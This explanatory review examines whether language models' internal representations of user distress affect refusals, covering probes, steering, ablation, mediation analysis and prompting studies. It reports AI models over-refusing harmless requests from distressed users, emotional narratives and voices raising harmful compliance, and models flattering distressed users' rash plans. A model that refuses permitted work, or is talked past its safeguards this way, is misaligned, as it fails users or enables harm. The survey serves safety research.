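# Do language models' internal representations of user distress change what they refuse?

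## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Companies train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse some requests, like those for help making a weapon. The training is imprecise, so models refuse some harmless requests and fulfil some harmful ones. The wording of a request affects whether a model refuses it, and that includes how the user sounds. The same request can come from someone calm or from someone frightened and overwhelmed. Does a model refuse the distressed user more or less often? If so, is that because the model has an internal representation of the user's distress, or for some other reason?

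### One request, two openings

Suppose two users ask a model the same question, "How do I cut the padlock off my own garden shed?" Before asking, one writes, "I feel settled this morning," and the other writes, "I am shaking and I can't calm down." The model gives the calm user advice about bolt cutters, but apologizes to the distressed user and suggests talking to a professional instead.

In *EmoRSS*, Miao, Ma and colleagues (2026) put calm and distressed openings before identical requests. In one case, they asked Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, how to construct a fictional story that resembles a deception. The model listed storytelling techniques when the opening described calm thoughts, but declined and recommended a mental health professional when it described racing thoughts and deep distress. Miao and colleagues define distress as an unpleasant and activated state, which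 places it on two scales that psychologists use for emotion, valence (how pleasant) and arousal (how activated). User distress in this sense is a property of the message, regardless of what the person who typed it feels.

The hypothesis is a chain of four parts, which runs from the shed owner's message to the apology:

text → representation of the user's distress → representation of refusal → response

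As the model processes the opening and the question, it computes long lists of numbers, and some pattern in them may represent the user's distress. Another pattern accompanies refusal, and when it is strong, the reply tends to start with words such as "I can't". The hypothesis is that the distress pattern strengthens the refusal pattern.

Any of these causal links could be missing. The model might represent the distress but use it only to choose a kinder first sentence before the advice about bolt cutters. Or the opening might push the model toward refusal without any representation of a distressed person, because words like "shaking" appeared near crisis-line numbers in the training data. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, propose that a shift in the model's emotion-related activity could directly make words typical of refusals, such as "sorry" and "can't",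 more likely, because those words have an emotional colouring of their own. This would produce the same apology as a refusal triggered by word associations.

### Whose emotion

"Emotion in a language model" can mean the distress that the model attributes to its user, the emotional tone of the text it writes, or an emotional state that researchers put the model itself into by telling it to act anxious or by altering its internal numbers. One can easily be present without another. For example, a model can answer a panicking user calmly, or write a panicking character for a calm novelist. The shed example concerns only the distress attributed to the user.

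In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), Chen, Wu and colleagues distinguish a chatbot's "user model", its representation of the person it is talking to, from its "system model", its representation of itself. They looked for representations of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, but did not test emotion. *Don't Get Too Excited* (2025) draws a similar distinction for emotion, between detecting what a human feels and adopting an emotional state to suit the dialogue.

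Psychologists need this distinction for people too. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses de Vignemont and Singer's definition of empathy as a feeling that matches another person's, arises from observing that person, and is accompanied by awareness that the other person is its source. Emotional contagion lacks that awareness. If a model's activations encoded distress but not whose distress it was, they would be closer to contagion, and it would be wrong to call them a representation of the user.

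Published experiments often fail to distinguish these things. In *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025), researchers steer a model toward an emotion and then ask it to pick the emotion that best describes its current state. *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025) reports that the user's initial emotion stays detectable inside the model for hundreds of tokens of the reply, and that a one-line instruction changes the tone of the output. The paper treats both findings as facts about a single internal emotional state.

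Sun and colleagues combine all of the senses. They computed emotion vectors from 211,225 labelled pieces of human text, so the vectors initially represent emotion in text that the model reads. They used these vectors to alter the model while it was writing, confirmed the effect by scoring the tone of its output, and measured refusal. They make no claim about what models experience. In their experiments, increasing arousal reduced refusals, whereas the distressed openings of Miao and colleagues, which express high arousal, increased refusals of harmless requests. These findings need not conflict, because the first concerns a change to the model and the second a property of the user's message.

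### Reading the activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector of numbers that the model computes at one layer for one token. In the version of Llama 2 that Chen and colleagues studied, each activation has 5,120 numbers. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, each layer reads from a running total called the residual stream and adds its own output to it. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) describes the stream as a passive channel that holds the sum of the original input and the outputs of all earlier layers. By the last token before the reply, the stream can hold information about the shed, the padlock and the shaking user at once.

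A concept may be spread across many of the 5,120 numbers, so researchers look for directions, which are weighted combinations of the numbers. If d is a direction of length 1, the dot product h·d measures how far the activation h extends along it. A direction is a candidate for representing distress if h·d is higher for distressed messages than for calm ones.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a concept from activations. The common linear version computes

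p = σ(θ·h + b)

where θ is a list of learned weights, b is a constant, and the function σ squeezes the result into a probability between 0 and 1. The weights θ themselves define a direction. To build a probe for distress, a researcher would collect activations from messages with the labels "distressed" and "calm", fit θ to some of them, and test it on the rest.

High accuracy on that test is weaker evidence of an internal representation than it seems. Chen and colleagues' best probes identified the right user attribute in 94 to 98% of held-out conversations. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained a classifier on short word sequences from the same conversations, without the model's activations, and it reached 92 to 98%. Language models wrote the conversations under instructions to make the attribute show, so on Garg's reading the accuracies can neither establish nor rule out an internal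 representation of the user. The shed message has the same problem, since a classifier that only counts words could get the label from "shaking". Even if the activations do contain information about the user, the model may never use it.

Sparse autoencoders find directions without labels. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few learned features:

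h ≈ z₁φ₁ + z₂φ₂ + z₃φ₃ + …

Each φ is the direction of one feature, each z is its strength, and most of the strengths are zero. Miao and colleagues used autoencoders with 16,384 features, of which 128 are active at a time. A researcher can look at which texts activate each feature, and might find one that responds to anxious messages. Mueller and colleagues class both probes and sparse autoencoders as correlational tools, which can show that a pattern accompanies a concept but not whether the pattern has any effect.

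### Changing the activations

To learn what a direction does, researchers alter the activation along it and let the model carry on. Steering adds a multiple of a direction v:

h′ = h + αv

A positive α adds more of the concept and a negative α takes some away. The direction v is often the difference between the average activations for two sets of prompts. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) obtained a direction for refusal this way. The strength α has no common unit. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues needed α = 100 for Google's Gemma 2 9B and 2.5 for Llama 3 8B in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), while Miao and colleagues measure α in standard deviations.

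Chen and colleagues steered a model's representation of the user in this way. Asked about travel to Hawaii, the unaltered model suggested both direct and connecting flights. When the researchers steered the representation toward low socioeconomic status, the model replied that there were no direct flights. An equivalent test for the shed example would keep the calm message unchanged, steer the representation toward distress, and check whether the answer still includes the bolt cutters.

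Ablation removes whatever part of the activation lies along a direction d of length 1:

h′ = h − (h·d)d

Suppose activations had only three numbers, the distress direction were d = (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the distressed shed message produced h = (2, 1, 3). The length of d is √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1, as the formula requires. Then:

- h·d = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 + 3 × 0 = 2
- (h·d)d = 2 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (1.2, 1.6, 0)
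- h′ = (2, 1, 3) − (1.2, 1.6, 0) = (0.8, −0.6, 3)

The new activation has no component along d, since 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0, and the third number is unchanged. Steering with α = −2 would have given the same result here, but for an activation with 5 units along d, it would leave 3, while ablation would leave 0. Ablation can also change the representation of a calm user, because a calm message may not have a value of zero along d. If the calm shed message has 0.5 units along d, for example, ablation removes them.

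### Counting refusals

Two rates describe the outcome. The benign refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that a model refuses, and the harmful compliance rate is the share of harmful requests that it fulfils. Either rate alone is easy to reduce to zero, the first by answering every request and the second by refusing every request. When Joad and colleagues steered models along eleven different refusal directions, refusals of harmful and harmless prompts rose together. Miao and colleagues tested SelfCD, which suppresses refusal words as the model writes. On distressed requests to Llama 3.1 8B, it cut benign refusals from 21.35% to 4.69% but raised harmful compliance from zero to 31.77%.

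The two rates together also distinguish two possible effects of distressed wording. If it raises benign refusal and lowers harmful compliance, the model has become more cautious overall. If it raises both rates, the model has become worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, which probably needs a different fix.

A count of refusals misses replies that offer comfort but no answer, such as one that consoles the shed owner and never mentions the padlock. Miao and colleagues therefore sorted each model's replies to 128 harmless requests from distressed users into direct answers, empathetic answers, empathetic deflections and refusals. Llama gave 98 of the 128 users a substantive answer.

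### Three causal questions

Let x be the wording, calm or distressed, and let M(x) be the model's representation of distress for that wording, for example the value of h·d. Let Y be the refusal outcome, which is 1 for a refusal and 0 for an answer, or a refusal rate when a researcher averages over many requests. Y(x, m) is the outcome when the wording is x and the researcher forces the representation to the value m. Without intervention, the outcome is Y(x, M(x)). Miao and colleagues use M for a score that compares how likely the model is to open with a refusing or a complying word. In this notation, their score is a version of Y.

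The total effect of the wording is

Y(distressed, M(distressed)) − Y(calm, M(calm))

A paired prompting experiment measures the total effect by sending the model two versions of the same request and comparing the replies. This requires no access to activations, but as Mueller and colleagues point out, a total effect does not show which components of the model are responsible.

Whether the representation is able to influence refusal is a separate matter, and steering and ablation address it. They measure the effect of forcing M to some value m:

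Y(x, m) − Y(x, M(x))

One could keep the calm shed message and set the model's representation of its distress to 10. If the model then refuses, the representation can affect refusal. But perhaps no real user's message ever produces a 10, in which case the result doesn't show how much the representation contributes to refusals in actual use. Joad and colleagues say they use their interventions to test whether refusal directions are relevant, not to establish mediation.

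Mediation is the part of a cause's effect that passes through a given intermediate variable. For distress it is

Y(calm, M(distressed)) − Y(calm, M(calm))

Pearl calls this the natural indirect effect in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013, first published in 2001). His example is a drug that causes headaches, so that patients take aspirin, which has its own effect on the disease. To isolate the effect that passes through the aspirin, researchers would withhold the drug and give each patient as much aspirin as they would have taken on the drug. This is rarely possible, because nobody can observe the same person both treated and untreated. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, pointed out that researchers can run a language model on the same input under both conditions. In their study of gender bias, the model's internal parts take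 the place of the aspirin. In GPT-2 small, altering 10 of the 144 attention heads, the parts that move information between words, had as much effect as altering all of them.

For the shed, the experiment is a swap. Run the distressed version and record its value along d, which was 2. Run the calm version, raise its value from 0.5 to 2, change nothing else, and let the model answer. Repeated over many harmless requests, the swap might give refusal rates like these, which are invented:

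| Wording | Representation at its calm value | Representation at its distressed value |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | 10% | 16% |
| Distressed | 21% | 25% |

The total effect is 25 − 10 = 15 percentage points, and the mediated effect is 16 − 10 = 6. *Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis* (2022) runs the swap the other way, keeping the changed wording and restoring the representation to its original value. In the table, this removes 25 − 21 = 4 points. The mediated share of the total is therefore 40% with the original wording and 27% with the changed wording. Pearl shows that direct and indirect effects sum to the total effect in linear models, but language models are not linear. Here the direct effect, with the wording changed and the representation held at its calm value, is 21 − 10 = 11 points. Adding the mediated effect of 6 gives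 17, which is more than the total of 15.

The swap answers the question about distress only if M is the user's distress. Miao and colleagues estimated how distressed openings shift a set of features aligned with refusal, then subtracted that shift. Their intervention therefore acts on the representation of refusal, and a positive result doesn't show whether the shift came from a representation of a distressed person or a mere association with words like "shaking". For their main results, they subtracted 20 times the estimated shift in Llama and 10 times in Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, and they caution against interpreting the effects of steering at this strength as the fraction of refusals that the features mediate.

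## Prompting experiments: refusal rates when emotion is added

Researchers first added emotion to prompts to improve models' answers, and only later to test whether it made the models less safe.

### Early experiments

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli*, added one of eleven sentences to the end of ordinary task prompts. One was "This is very important to my career", and several others encouraged the model to believe in its abilities. They called the method EmotionPrompt and reported relative gains of 8% on one set of tasks and 115% on another. But on the first set, without worked examples in the prompt, six models averaged 51.65% with the original prompts and 51.98% with the added sentences, and GPT-4's score fell from 80.75% to 78.96%. The average reaches 55.24% only if one picks the best sentences after seeing the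 results. Joshi, Sharma and colleagues, in *Sticks and Stones*, use emotional prompting as a case study of how claims about model behaviour often rest on fewer than 50 observations per condition and no hypothesis stated in advance.

The sentences in EmotionPrompt are mostly meant to motivate the model. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) came closer to simulating an emotional user by putting first-person sentences about happiness, fear, sadness and three other emotions before benchmark questions. Accuracy barely changed, and "extremely afraid" had little more effect than "afraid". On grade-school mathematics, a DeepSeek model scored 94.97% with no emotion and 95.07% with a fearful opening, but 92.80% when the researchers also paraphrased the question. A fair test of distress therefore has to keep the wording of the request the same. Zhao and colleagues did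 not test refusals, but they warn that effects may be larger in safety-sensitive conversations.

In *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity*, Patel, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested only GPT-4o mini, using sentences that expressed joy, encouragement, anger or insecurity and were rated from 1 to 10 for intensity. They measured accuracy, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and toxicity. Accuracy changed by at most two percentage points, which is less than the variation in the score without emotional sentences, from 89% to 93% across comparisons. Insecurity, the closest of the four emotions to distress, barely changed accuracy but made the model's feedback on arguments, poems and mathematics less positive. GPT-4o mini wrote most of the emotional sentences, replied to them and judged the replies, and Patel and colleagues ran no significance tests, so these results are weak evidence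 about other models.

Coda-Forno, Witte and colleagues (2023) tried to make the models themselves anxious in *Inducing anxiety in large language models can induce bias*. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write about things that made them anxious, then put these texts before an anxiety questionnaire and before questions that invite stereotypes. One question described a grandfather and a grandson booking a taxi and asked who was uncomfortable with the phone, though the text gave no way to know. Across six models, anxious texts increased biased answers compared with no text, but neutral texts did so to an indistinguishable degree. The increase over no text therefore can't by itself be attributed to anxiety, although texts that produced higher anxiety scores did go with somewhat more bias.

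*Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models* (Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues, 2025) used first-person accounts of trauma, based on material for training psychologists and psychiatrists, instead of texts written by the models. The researchers told GPT-4 to answer an anxiety questionnaire about its "current state". The accounts raised its average score from 30.8 to 67.8 on a scale from 20 to 80, and a military narrative produced the highest score, 77.2. The researchers call "state anxiety" a metaphor for these answers. They did not measure refusals, but a later experiment that did used their narratives.

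### FreakOut-LLM

Kuznetsov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *FreakOut-LLM*, put these narratives in the system prompt, which a model receives before the user's first message and which normally holds the operator's instructions. The user's message contained one of 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard test set. The researchers used five stressful texts (a military patrol, an ambush, a natural disaster, a road accident and an attack by a stranger), six relaxing ones, and two neutral ones, about two-chamber legislatures and vacuum cleaners. As a baseline, they also sent every request with no system prompt.

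They tested ten models and had a separate classifier judge whether each reply clearly fulfilled the harmful request. The classifier saw the request and the reply but not the narrative, so a stressful text could not sway its verdict directly. Vague answers did not count as compliance. The main results are:

| System prompt | Queries | Harmful replies | Harmful compliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,200 | 94 | 1.81% |
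| Neutral | 10,400 | 164 | 1.58% |
| Relaxing | 31,200 | 501 | 1.61% |
| Stressful | 26,000 | 679 | 2.61% |

Under stress, 679 of 26,000 replies were harmful, compared with 164 of 10,400 under neutral text (odds ratio 1.67, 95% confidence interval 1.41 to 1.99). That is about one extra harmful reply per hundred requests, a relative increase of 65% over neutral text. The relative increase over no system prompt was about 44%. Relaxing text made no detectable difference.

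For comparison, Kuznetsov and colleagues cite attacks that build persuasion into the harmful request itself and succeed more than 90% of the time.

The models differed a good deal:

| Model | Odds ratio, stress against neutral | 95% interval | Change in harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3.09 | 1.73 to 5.54 | up 2.52 points |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 2.66 | 1.31 to 5.38 | up 1.40 points |
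| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.21 | 0.49 to 9.96 | up 0.23 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.17 | 1.02 to 4.63 | up 0.88 points |
| Command R7B | 1.75 | 1.06 to 2.90 | up 1.33 points |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.64 | 0.95 to 2.85 | up 0.96 points |
| GPT-5 mini | 1.40 | 0.29 to 6.75 | up 0.08 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.38 | 1.04 to 1.83 | up 2.25 points |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.30 | 0.83 to 2.03 | up 0.73 points |
| Phi-4 | 0.80 | 0.15 to 4.37 | down 0.04 points |

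Qwen3-8B's refusal rate tripled, from 1.25% to 3.77%. Five models showed a statistically significant increase, though for Llama, Command R7B and Gemini the confidence interval only just excludes an odds ratio of 1 (no effect).

Kuznetsov and colleagues suggest that the safety training of GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast may partially resist emotional manipulation. The data contain too few harmful replies to tell whether this is true of the first two. Based on the published rates, GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Phi-4 each gave 2 harmful replies to 1,040 requests under neutral text. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 11 in 2,600 under stress, more than double its neutral rate. These models rarely comply with AdvBench requests in any condition, and an experiment of this size could miss a doubling of the harmful reply rate in any of them.

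### Was it the stress?

The significance test treats the 26,000 stress queries as independent observations of "stress", but the researchers produced them by combining just five texts with the same requests and models. If one text contains a phrase that weakens refusals, that phrase appears in 5,200 queries. The neutral condition uses only two texts. Showing that the result holds for stressful texts in general would require more texts, because adding requests would only make the estimate for these particular texts more precise.

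Kuznetsov and colleagues list results text by text for the five models with downloadable weights, which they could also score on psychological questionnaires. For the short versions of the texts, the stress scores (in standard deviations from the overall mean) and compliance rates were:

| Text | Stress score | Harmful compliance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ambush | +0.82 | 4.19% |
| Attack by a stranger | +0.80 | 4.12% |
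| Disaster | +0.83 | 3.77% |
| Accident | +0.74 | 3.69% |
| Military | +1.08 | 3.23% |
| Six relaxing texts | −0.94 to −0.23 | 1.96% to 2.73% |
| Vacuum cleaner | −1.10 | 2.54% |
| Legislature | −0.75 | 2.35% |

All five stressful texts rank above both neutral ones. If the labels made no difference, this would happen by chance 1 time in 21, which is much weaker evidence than the reported p-value of less than 0.001. But the stressful texts also rank above all six relaxing texts, and the chance of the whole pattern is 1 in 1,287. So something about these narratives probably weakens refusals in these five models, although in the long versions the military text (2.85%) falls below one of the relaxing texts (3.04%). The narratives are also more alike than five separate texts would normally be, because Ben-Zion and colleagues had GPT-4 draft the variations, then edited them to match in style and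 length.

That "something" could be danger rather than stress, since every stressful text describes serious danger and no relaxing or neutral text does. After processing an account of combat, a model might treat a request about weapons as part of the same story, even if the narrator is calm. An unemotional report of the same ambush would help separate danger from distress, but the experiment does not include one.

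The military text produces the least harmful compliance of the five stressful texts, even though it scores highest on all four distress questionnaires (anxiety, depression, stress overload and momentary tension) when its short and long versions are averaged. If stress were the cause, one would also expect more stressful texts to have more effect. Kuznetsov and colleagues propose that the mix of emotions matters more than the amount of stress. They point to the ambush text, which combines high depression and anxiety scores with the highest compliance. However, the military text scores higher on both depression and anxiety.

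### The questionnaire scores

Kuznetsov and colleagues also argue that a model's measured psychological state predicts whether it will comply with harmful requests. To score a model, they put a questionnaire item after the narrative and calculated the probability that the model assigned to each answer, such as "never" or "always". Across 22 versions of the texts, the scores correlated strongly with compliance, most strongly for the depression questionnaire (0.755).

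Much of this correlation comes from the gap between two clusters: stressful texts score high on both measures, and all other texts score low on both. Any property that separates the clusters, such as the number of words about injury, would produce a similar correlation. Among the ten stressful versions alone, the published scores show that compliance has a correlation of about −0.1 with depression and about −0.8 with momentary tension. Ten points from five stories are too few to establish a negative relationship, but they don't support the idea that more measured distress leads to more compliance.

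Even a strong correlation between questionnaire scores and compliance within the stressful texts would not establish causation. A frightening narrative makes "always" a more fitting answer to a question about worry, because that answer agrees with the story. The same narrative may weaken refusals through a separate mechanism, in which case the score would predict compliance without contributing to it. Kuznetsov and colleagues did not intervene on activations, so they could not test for mediation.

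Kuznetsov and colleagues offer three possible mechanisms. A distressed context might strengthen the model's aim of helping relative to its aim of staying safe, safety training might include too few emotional contexts, or the narrative might draw the model's attention toward threats and away from the harm in the request. The relaxing texts are evidence against the second explanation, because they were also emotional and unusual to put before a harmful request, yet they had no effect. The other two explanations remain untested, and the researchers suggest testing them by examining the open models' internals.

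### Whose distress?

Another problem is that a first-person account of an ambush in the system prompt could be read as a character for the model to play, background about the user, or simply a passage of text. The user then makes a harmful request without any sign of distress. FreakOut-LLM therefore shows an effect of frightening context, but it does not show that distressed users can get more harmful help. The experiment also included no harmless requests, so it cannot show whether the models became more willing to comply overall or worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

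When the cue clearly concerns the user, refusals can increase instead. In *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, Yildirim (2026) gave models 176 harmful multi-step tasks that required tools, along with harmless counterparts. Some prompts began with a short biography of a project coordinator who likes films and travel. Others added the sentence "I have a mental health condition" to that biography. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 27.8% of the harmless tasks with no biography, 38.1% with the ordinary one and 46.0% with the disclosure. DeepSeek 3.2's refusal rate on the harmful tasks rose across the same three conditions, from 47.7% to 56.8% to 61.9%.

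These models became more cautious with both kinds of task, but more than half of Claude's increase came from the mention of films and travel. The disclosure added a modest effect, which for many models was not significant after Yildirim corrected for the number of comparisons. In a smaller test, sentences about a physical disability or a chronic illness did not consistently have the same effect, so the mental health wording may matter in particular. That could reflect a judgment that the user is vulnerable, or a safety rule that reacts to keywords. The disclosure also expresses no distress. Miao and colleagues did put distress in the user's message, and they found a shift toward refusing harmless requests but no consistent shift for harmful ones.

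Neither Kuznetsov and colleagues nor Yildirim tested the same text in both the system prompt and the user's message, so their opposite results could come from the position of the text, its content, or the different tasks and models.

A model can refuse distressed users more often and still agree more with their plans. *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* (Shin, Han et al., 2026) tested six commercial models with simulated users who were about to make a rash decision, such as quitting a job to write full-time on the basis of about $75 a month in income. The users gave the same facts over the same number of messages, with or without expressions of burnout, loneliness and desperation. The models' endorsement of the plan rose from 18.6 to 31.5 on a 100-point scale when the user was distressed. Spreading the facts over several messages without emotion had a smaller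 effect that was not statistically significant.

The increase was significant in five models and largest in Gemini 3.1 Pro, which rose from 25.0 to 47.6. Claude Opus 4.8 fell slightly, from 10.1 to 6.9, which could easily be chance. These conversations contained nothing to refuse, so the scores concern only advice. The emotional sentences also carry information about the decision. For example, the would-be writer's "I can only breathe when I write" expresses distress but is also a reason to write.

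### The same words in a different voice

A speaker can sound frightened without adding any words, so speech lets researchers vary the emotion of a request while keeping its wording fixed. In *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a speech generator to produce the 520 AdvBench requests in neutral, angry, disgusted, fearful, happy and sad voices. They produced every emotion except neutral at low, medium and high intensity, for a total of 8,320 recordings. At least three human listeners checked each recording, and for the emotional ones they had to agree on the emotion and its intensity. The speaker's identity stayed the same across emotions.

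Feng and colleagues played the recordings to ten models that accept audio. They counted replies without standard refusal phrases, and separately had GPT-4o judge whether each reply followed the request and gave harmful information. The two measures can differ widely. SALMONN 7B failed to use a refusal phrase in 87% of its replies to speech, but only 28% were unsafe. The second measure is closer to harmful compliance, and for the voices most relevant to distress it gave these rates:

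| Model | Written request | Neutral voice | Fearful voice | Sad voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 2.31% | 1.54% | 1.47% | 2.76% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.96% | 0.19% | 0.26% | 0.38% |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 2.88% | 0.38% | 1.03% | 0.83% |
| SALMONN 7B | 23.65% | 34.23% | 21.73% | 30.19% |
| SALMONN 13B | 48.46% | 72.88% | 72.88% | 72.56% |
| Typhoon-audio | 45.19% | 64.04% | 67.50% | 69.29% |
| SpeechGPT | 19.04% | 17.50% | 14.36% | 16.35% |
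| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 1.15% | 3.27% | 4.62% | 3.14% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 2.12% | 1.73% | 2.63% | 1.99% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.35% | 3.08% | 2.89% | 2.82% |

Compared with a neutral voice, a fearful voice raised the unsafe rate in five models, lowered it in four and left one unchanged. A sad voice raised it in five and lowered it in five. Some shifts were large, such as the 12.5-point drop for SALMONN 7B with a fearful voice, but they had no common direction. Feng and colleagues also conclude that no single emotion makes all the models less safe. For example, anger had the biggest effect on MiniCPM-o 2.6, and disgust had the biggest effect on Gemini 2.0 Flash.

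They also report that medium intensity often posed the greatest risk. For each model, they compared intensities only for the emotion that had produced its highest unsafe rate. Medium was the riskiest level in five of the ten models, low in two and high in two, and Qwen2.5-Omni had the same rate at all three. With 520 recordings per level, some differences amount to very few replies. For example, DeSTA2.5-Audio gave about six unsafe replies to fearful speech at low intensity, seven at medium and three at high. The results are evidence against a simple rule that stronger emotion makes models less safe, but they don't establish that medium intensity is generally the most dangerous.

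*AOR-Bench* (Yang, Chun and colleagues, 2026) tested harmless spoken requests that sound harmful without their background audio, such as the noise of an emergency response. It too varied the speaker's emotion while keeping the words fixed. A Gemini 2.5 model wrongly refused 65.8% of requests in a neutral voice and 67.3% in a fearful one, while Qwen3-Omni's rate fell from 49.8% to 45.5%. A happy voice moved both rates in the same direction and slightly further, to 68.5% and 44.5%, so these two models were probably not reacting to distress in particular.

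## Evidence from probes: whether models encode emotion, and whose

Prompting experiments compare a model's inputs with its outputs. To find out whether the model represents emotion internally, researchers try to read emotion from its activations.

### From labelled text to a direction

Researchers run labelled texts through the model. They either compare the average activations for different emotions or train a probe, then test the result on new texts. Because a text has one activation per token, they average the activations across tokens or keep only the last token's.

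Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026), in *From Encoding to Generation*, did both with Llama 3.2 3B. They used 4,000 short descriptions of events, 400 for each of ten emotions. For example, "A tornado came through my area last week" had the label "terrified". For each emotion e, they calculated a direction

d_e = μ_e − μ

where μ_e is the average activation for that emotion and μ is the average for all ten. They also trained a probe at every layer on 80% of the descriptions. The best one, at layer 11 of 28, identified the emotion in 63.6% of the remaining descriptions. Guessing would give 10%, but a classifier that saw only which words each description contained reached 54.6%. The activations therefore added nine percentage points to what the vocabulary already gave away, and a stronger text classifier might narrow that gap.

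These methods had early success with sentiment, meaning whether a text is positive or negative. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, gave models sentences such as "I thought this movie was horrible, I hated it" and looked for a sentiment direction in five ways, including a difference of averages and a probe. In GPT-2 small, the five directions had cosine similarities of 0.73 to 0.99 with one another, where 1 means identical, and at most 0.03 with a random direction.

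Tigges and colleagues also tested whether models use the direction. They took film reviews that Pythia 2.8B, a small research model, had classified correctly as positive or negative, and ablated the direction at every token and layer. Accuracy fell from 100% to 62%, where guessing would give 50%. Ablating random directions changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. In Pythia 1.4B, they swapped the values of positive and negative phrases along a direction trained specifically so that the swap would reverse the model's classification. The swap reversed it in 53.5% of cases, compared with only 17.4% when they used the simple difference of averages as the direction.

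A single direction captures less of an individual text than these results suggest. In *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write about 221 everyday events, each with a good and a bad outcome, in four tones and for four audiences. In one event, a restaurant changes a reservation time and either explains the change clearly or confuses everyone. Across three models, the average difference between representations of the good and bad versions pointed in nearly the same direction for new events as for the training events (median cosine similarity 0.95 to 0.98). But for a typical pair, that shared direction accounted for only 17 to 30% of the squared length of the difference. Part of the rest varied systematically with tone and audience.

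If distress is similar, ablating one distress direction would leave most of the difference between distressed and calm messages intact, so a model that still refused afterward might still be responding to distress. Sentiment is also a poor substitute for distress, because distress requires arousal as well as unpleasantness, and a sentence like "The film was dull" is negative but calm.

### Recognizing an emotion in a text

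Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, studied how models name the emotion in a text. They used 6,800 texts in which people described an event that had made them feel a particular emotion, such as "A housemate came at me with a knife" for fear. They prompted ten models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, to choose among twelve emotions and "neutral". Every model matched the writer's label about 40% of the time or more, compared with about 50% for human readers. For each model, Tak and colleagues then kept only the texts it had labelled correctly, which left at least 2,700.

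Linear probes were trained on the models' activations at the last token before the answer. In Llama 3.2 1B, their accuracy rose until layer 10 of 16 and then levelled off. In the other models, it also levelled off around the middle layers. A probe with an extra layer of its own, which can detect more complicated patterns, was considerably more accurate in the early layers but also peaked around layer 10. Early layers therefore contain information about the emotion in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

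Tak and colleagues tested whether the middle layers matter for the answer by copying activations from a description of one emotion into the model's processing of another and checking whether the answer changed to match. In Llama 3.2 1B, copying the residual stream had no effect in the early layers but usually changed the answer from layer 10 onward. This is expected in the last layers, where the stream already contains a nearly finished answer. Copying only the output of the attention heads is more informative, and this changed the answer only around layers 9 to 11. Setting those outputs to zero reduced accuracy, while doing the same in later layers had little effect. When the prompt asked for the first word of the description instead of the emotion, the final layers mattered most, so the model does not rely mainly on its middle layers for every question.

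Tak and colleagues also steered the model's assessment of the event. In psychology, appraisal theory holds that people's emotions depend on how they evaluate a situation, such as whether it is pleasant and who is responsible for it. The writers had rated their events on these qualities, so the researchers could train probes to predict the ratings. At layer 9 of Llama 3.2 1B, adding the direction for "someone else is responsible" made the model answer "anger" more often, and subtracting it made the model answer "guilt" more often. The same changes had much less effect in the final layers. These results fit the theory, but Tak and colleagues caution that the appraisals may only correlate with the emotions in the model.

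These experiments provide less evidence about a user who never mentions emotion and only wants to open a shed. The prompt told the models to name an emotion, and the researchers kept only correct answers, so the writer's emotion was always also the word the model was about to output. The probe could have been detecting either. Bollepally and colleagues asked no question when they trained their probes, so their result is better evidence that a model encodes emotion unprompted, but those probes scored within nine points of a word count.

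### Expressing an emotion

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, looked instead for the parts of a model that give its own writing an emotional tone. They used 480 short accounts of everyday situations with good, neutral or bad outcomes and no emotion words. Llama 3.2 3B replied to each account six times, instructed to express anger, sadness, happiness, fear, surprise or disgust. For example, it had to reply angrily to an account of a brainstorming session that led to a successful product launch. For each account, the researchers subtracted the average activation across the six replies from each reply's activation, to remove what the replies had in common. They then averaged the results for each emotion across all the accounts, which gave one direction per emotion.

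They then traced these directions to individual neurons and attention heads. A neuron here is a unit that adds a fixed vector w to the residual stream, multiplied by the neuron's current activity g. Its contribution to an emotion with direction v is

c = g(w·v)

so a neuron contributes a lot if it is very active and its vector points along the emotion direction. For attention heads, the researchers set each head to zero and measured how far the activation moved back along the direction. In Llama, removing the top two to four neurons in each layer had a large effect, and removing more added little.

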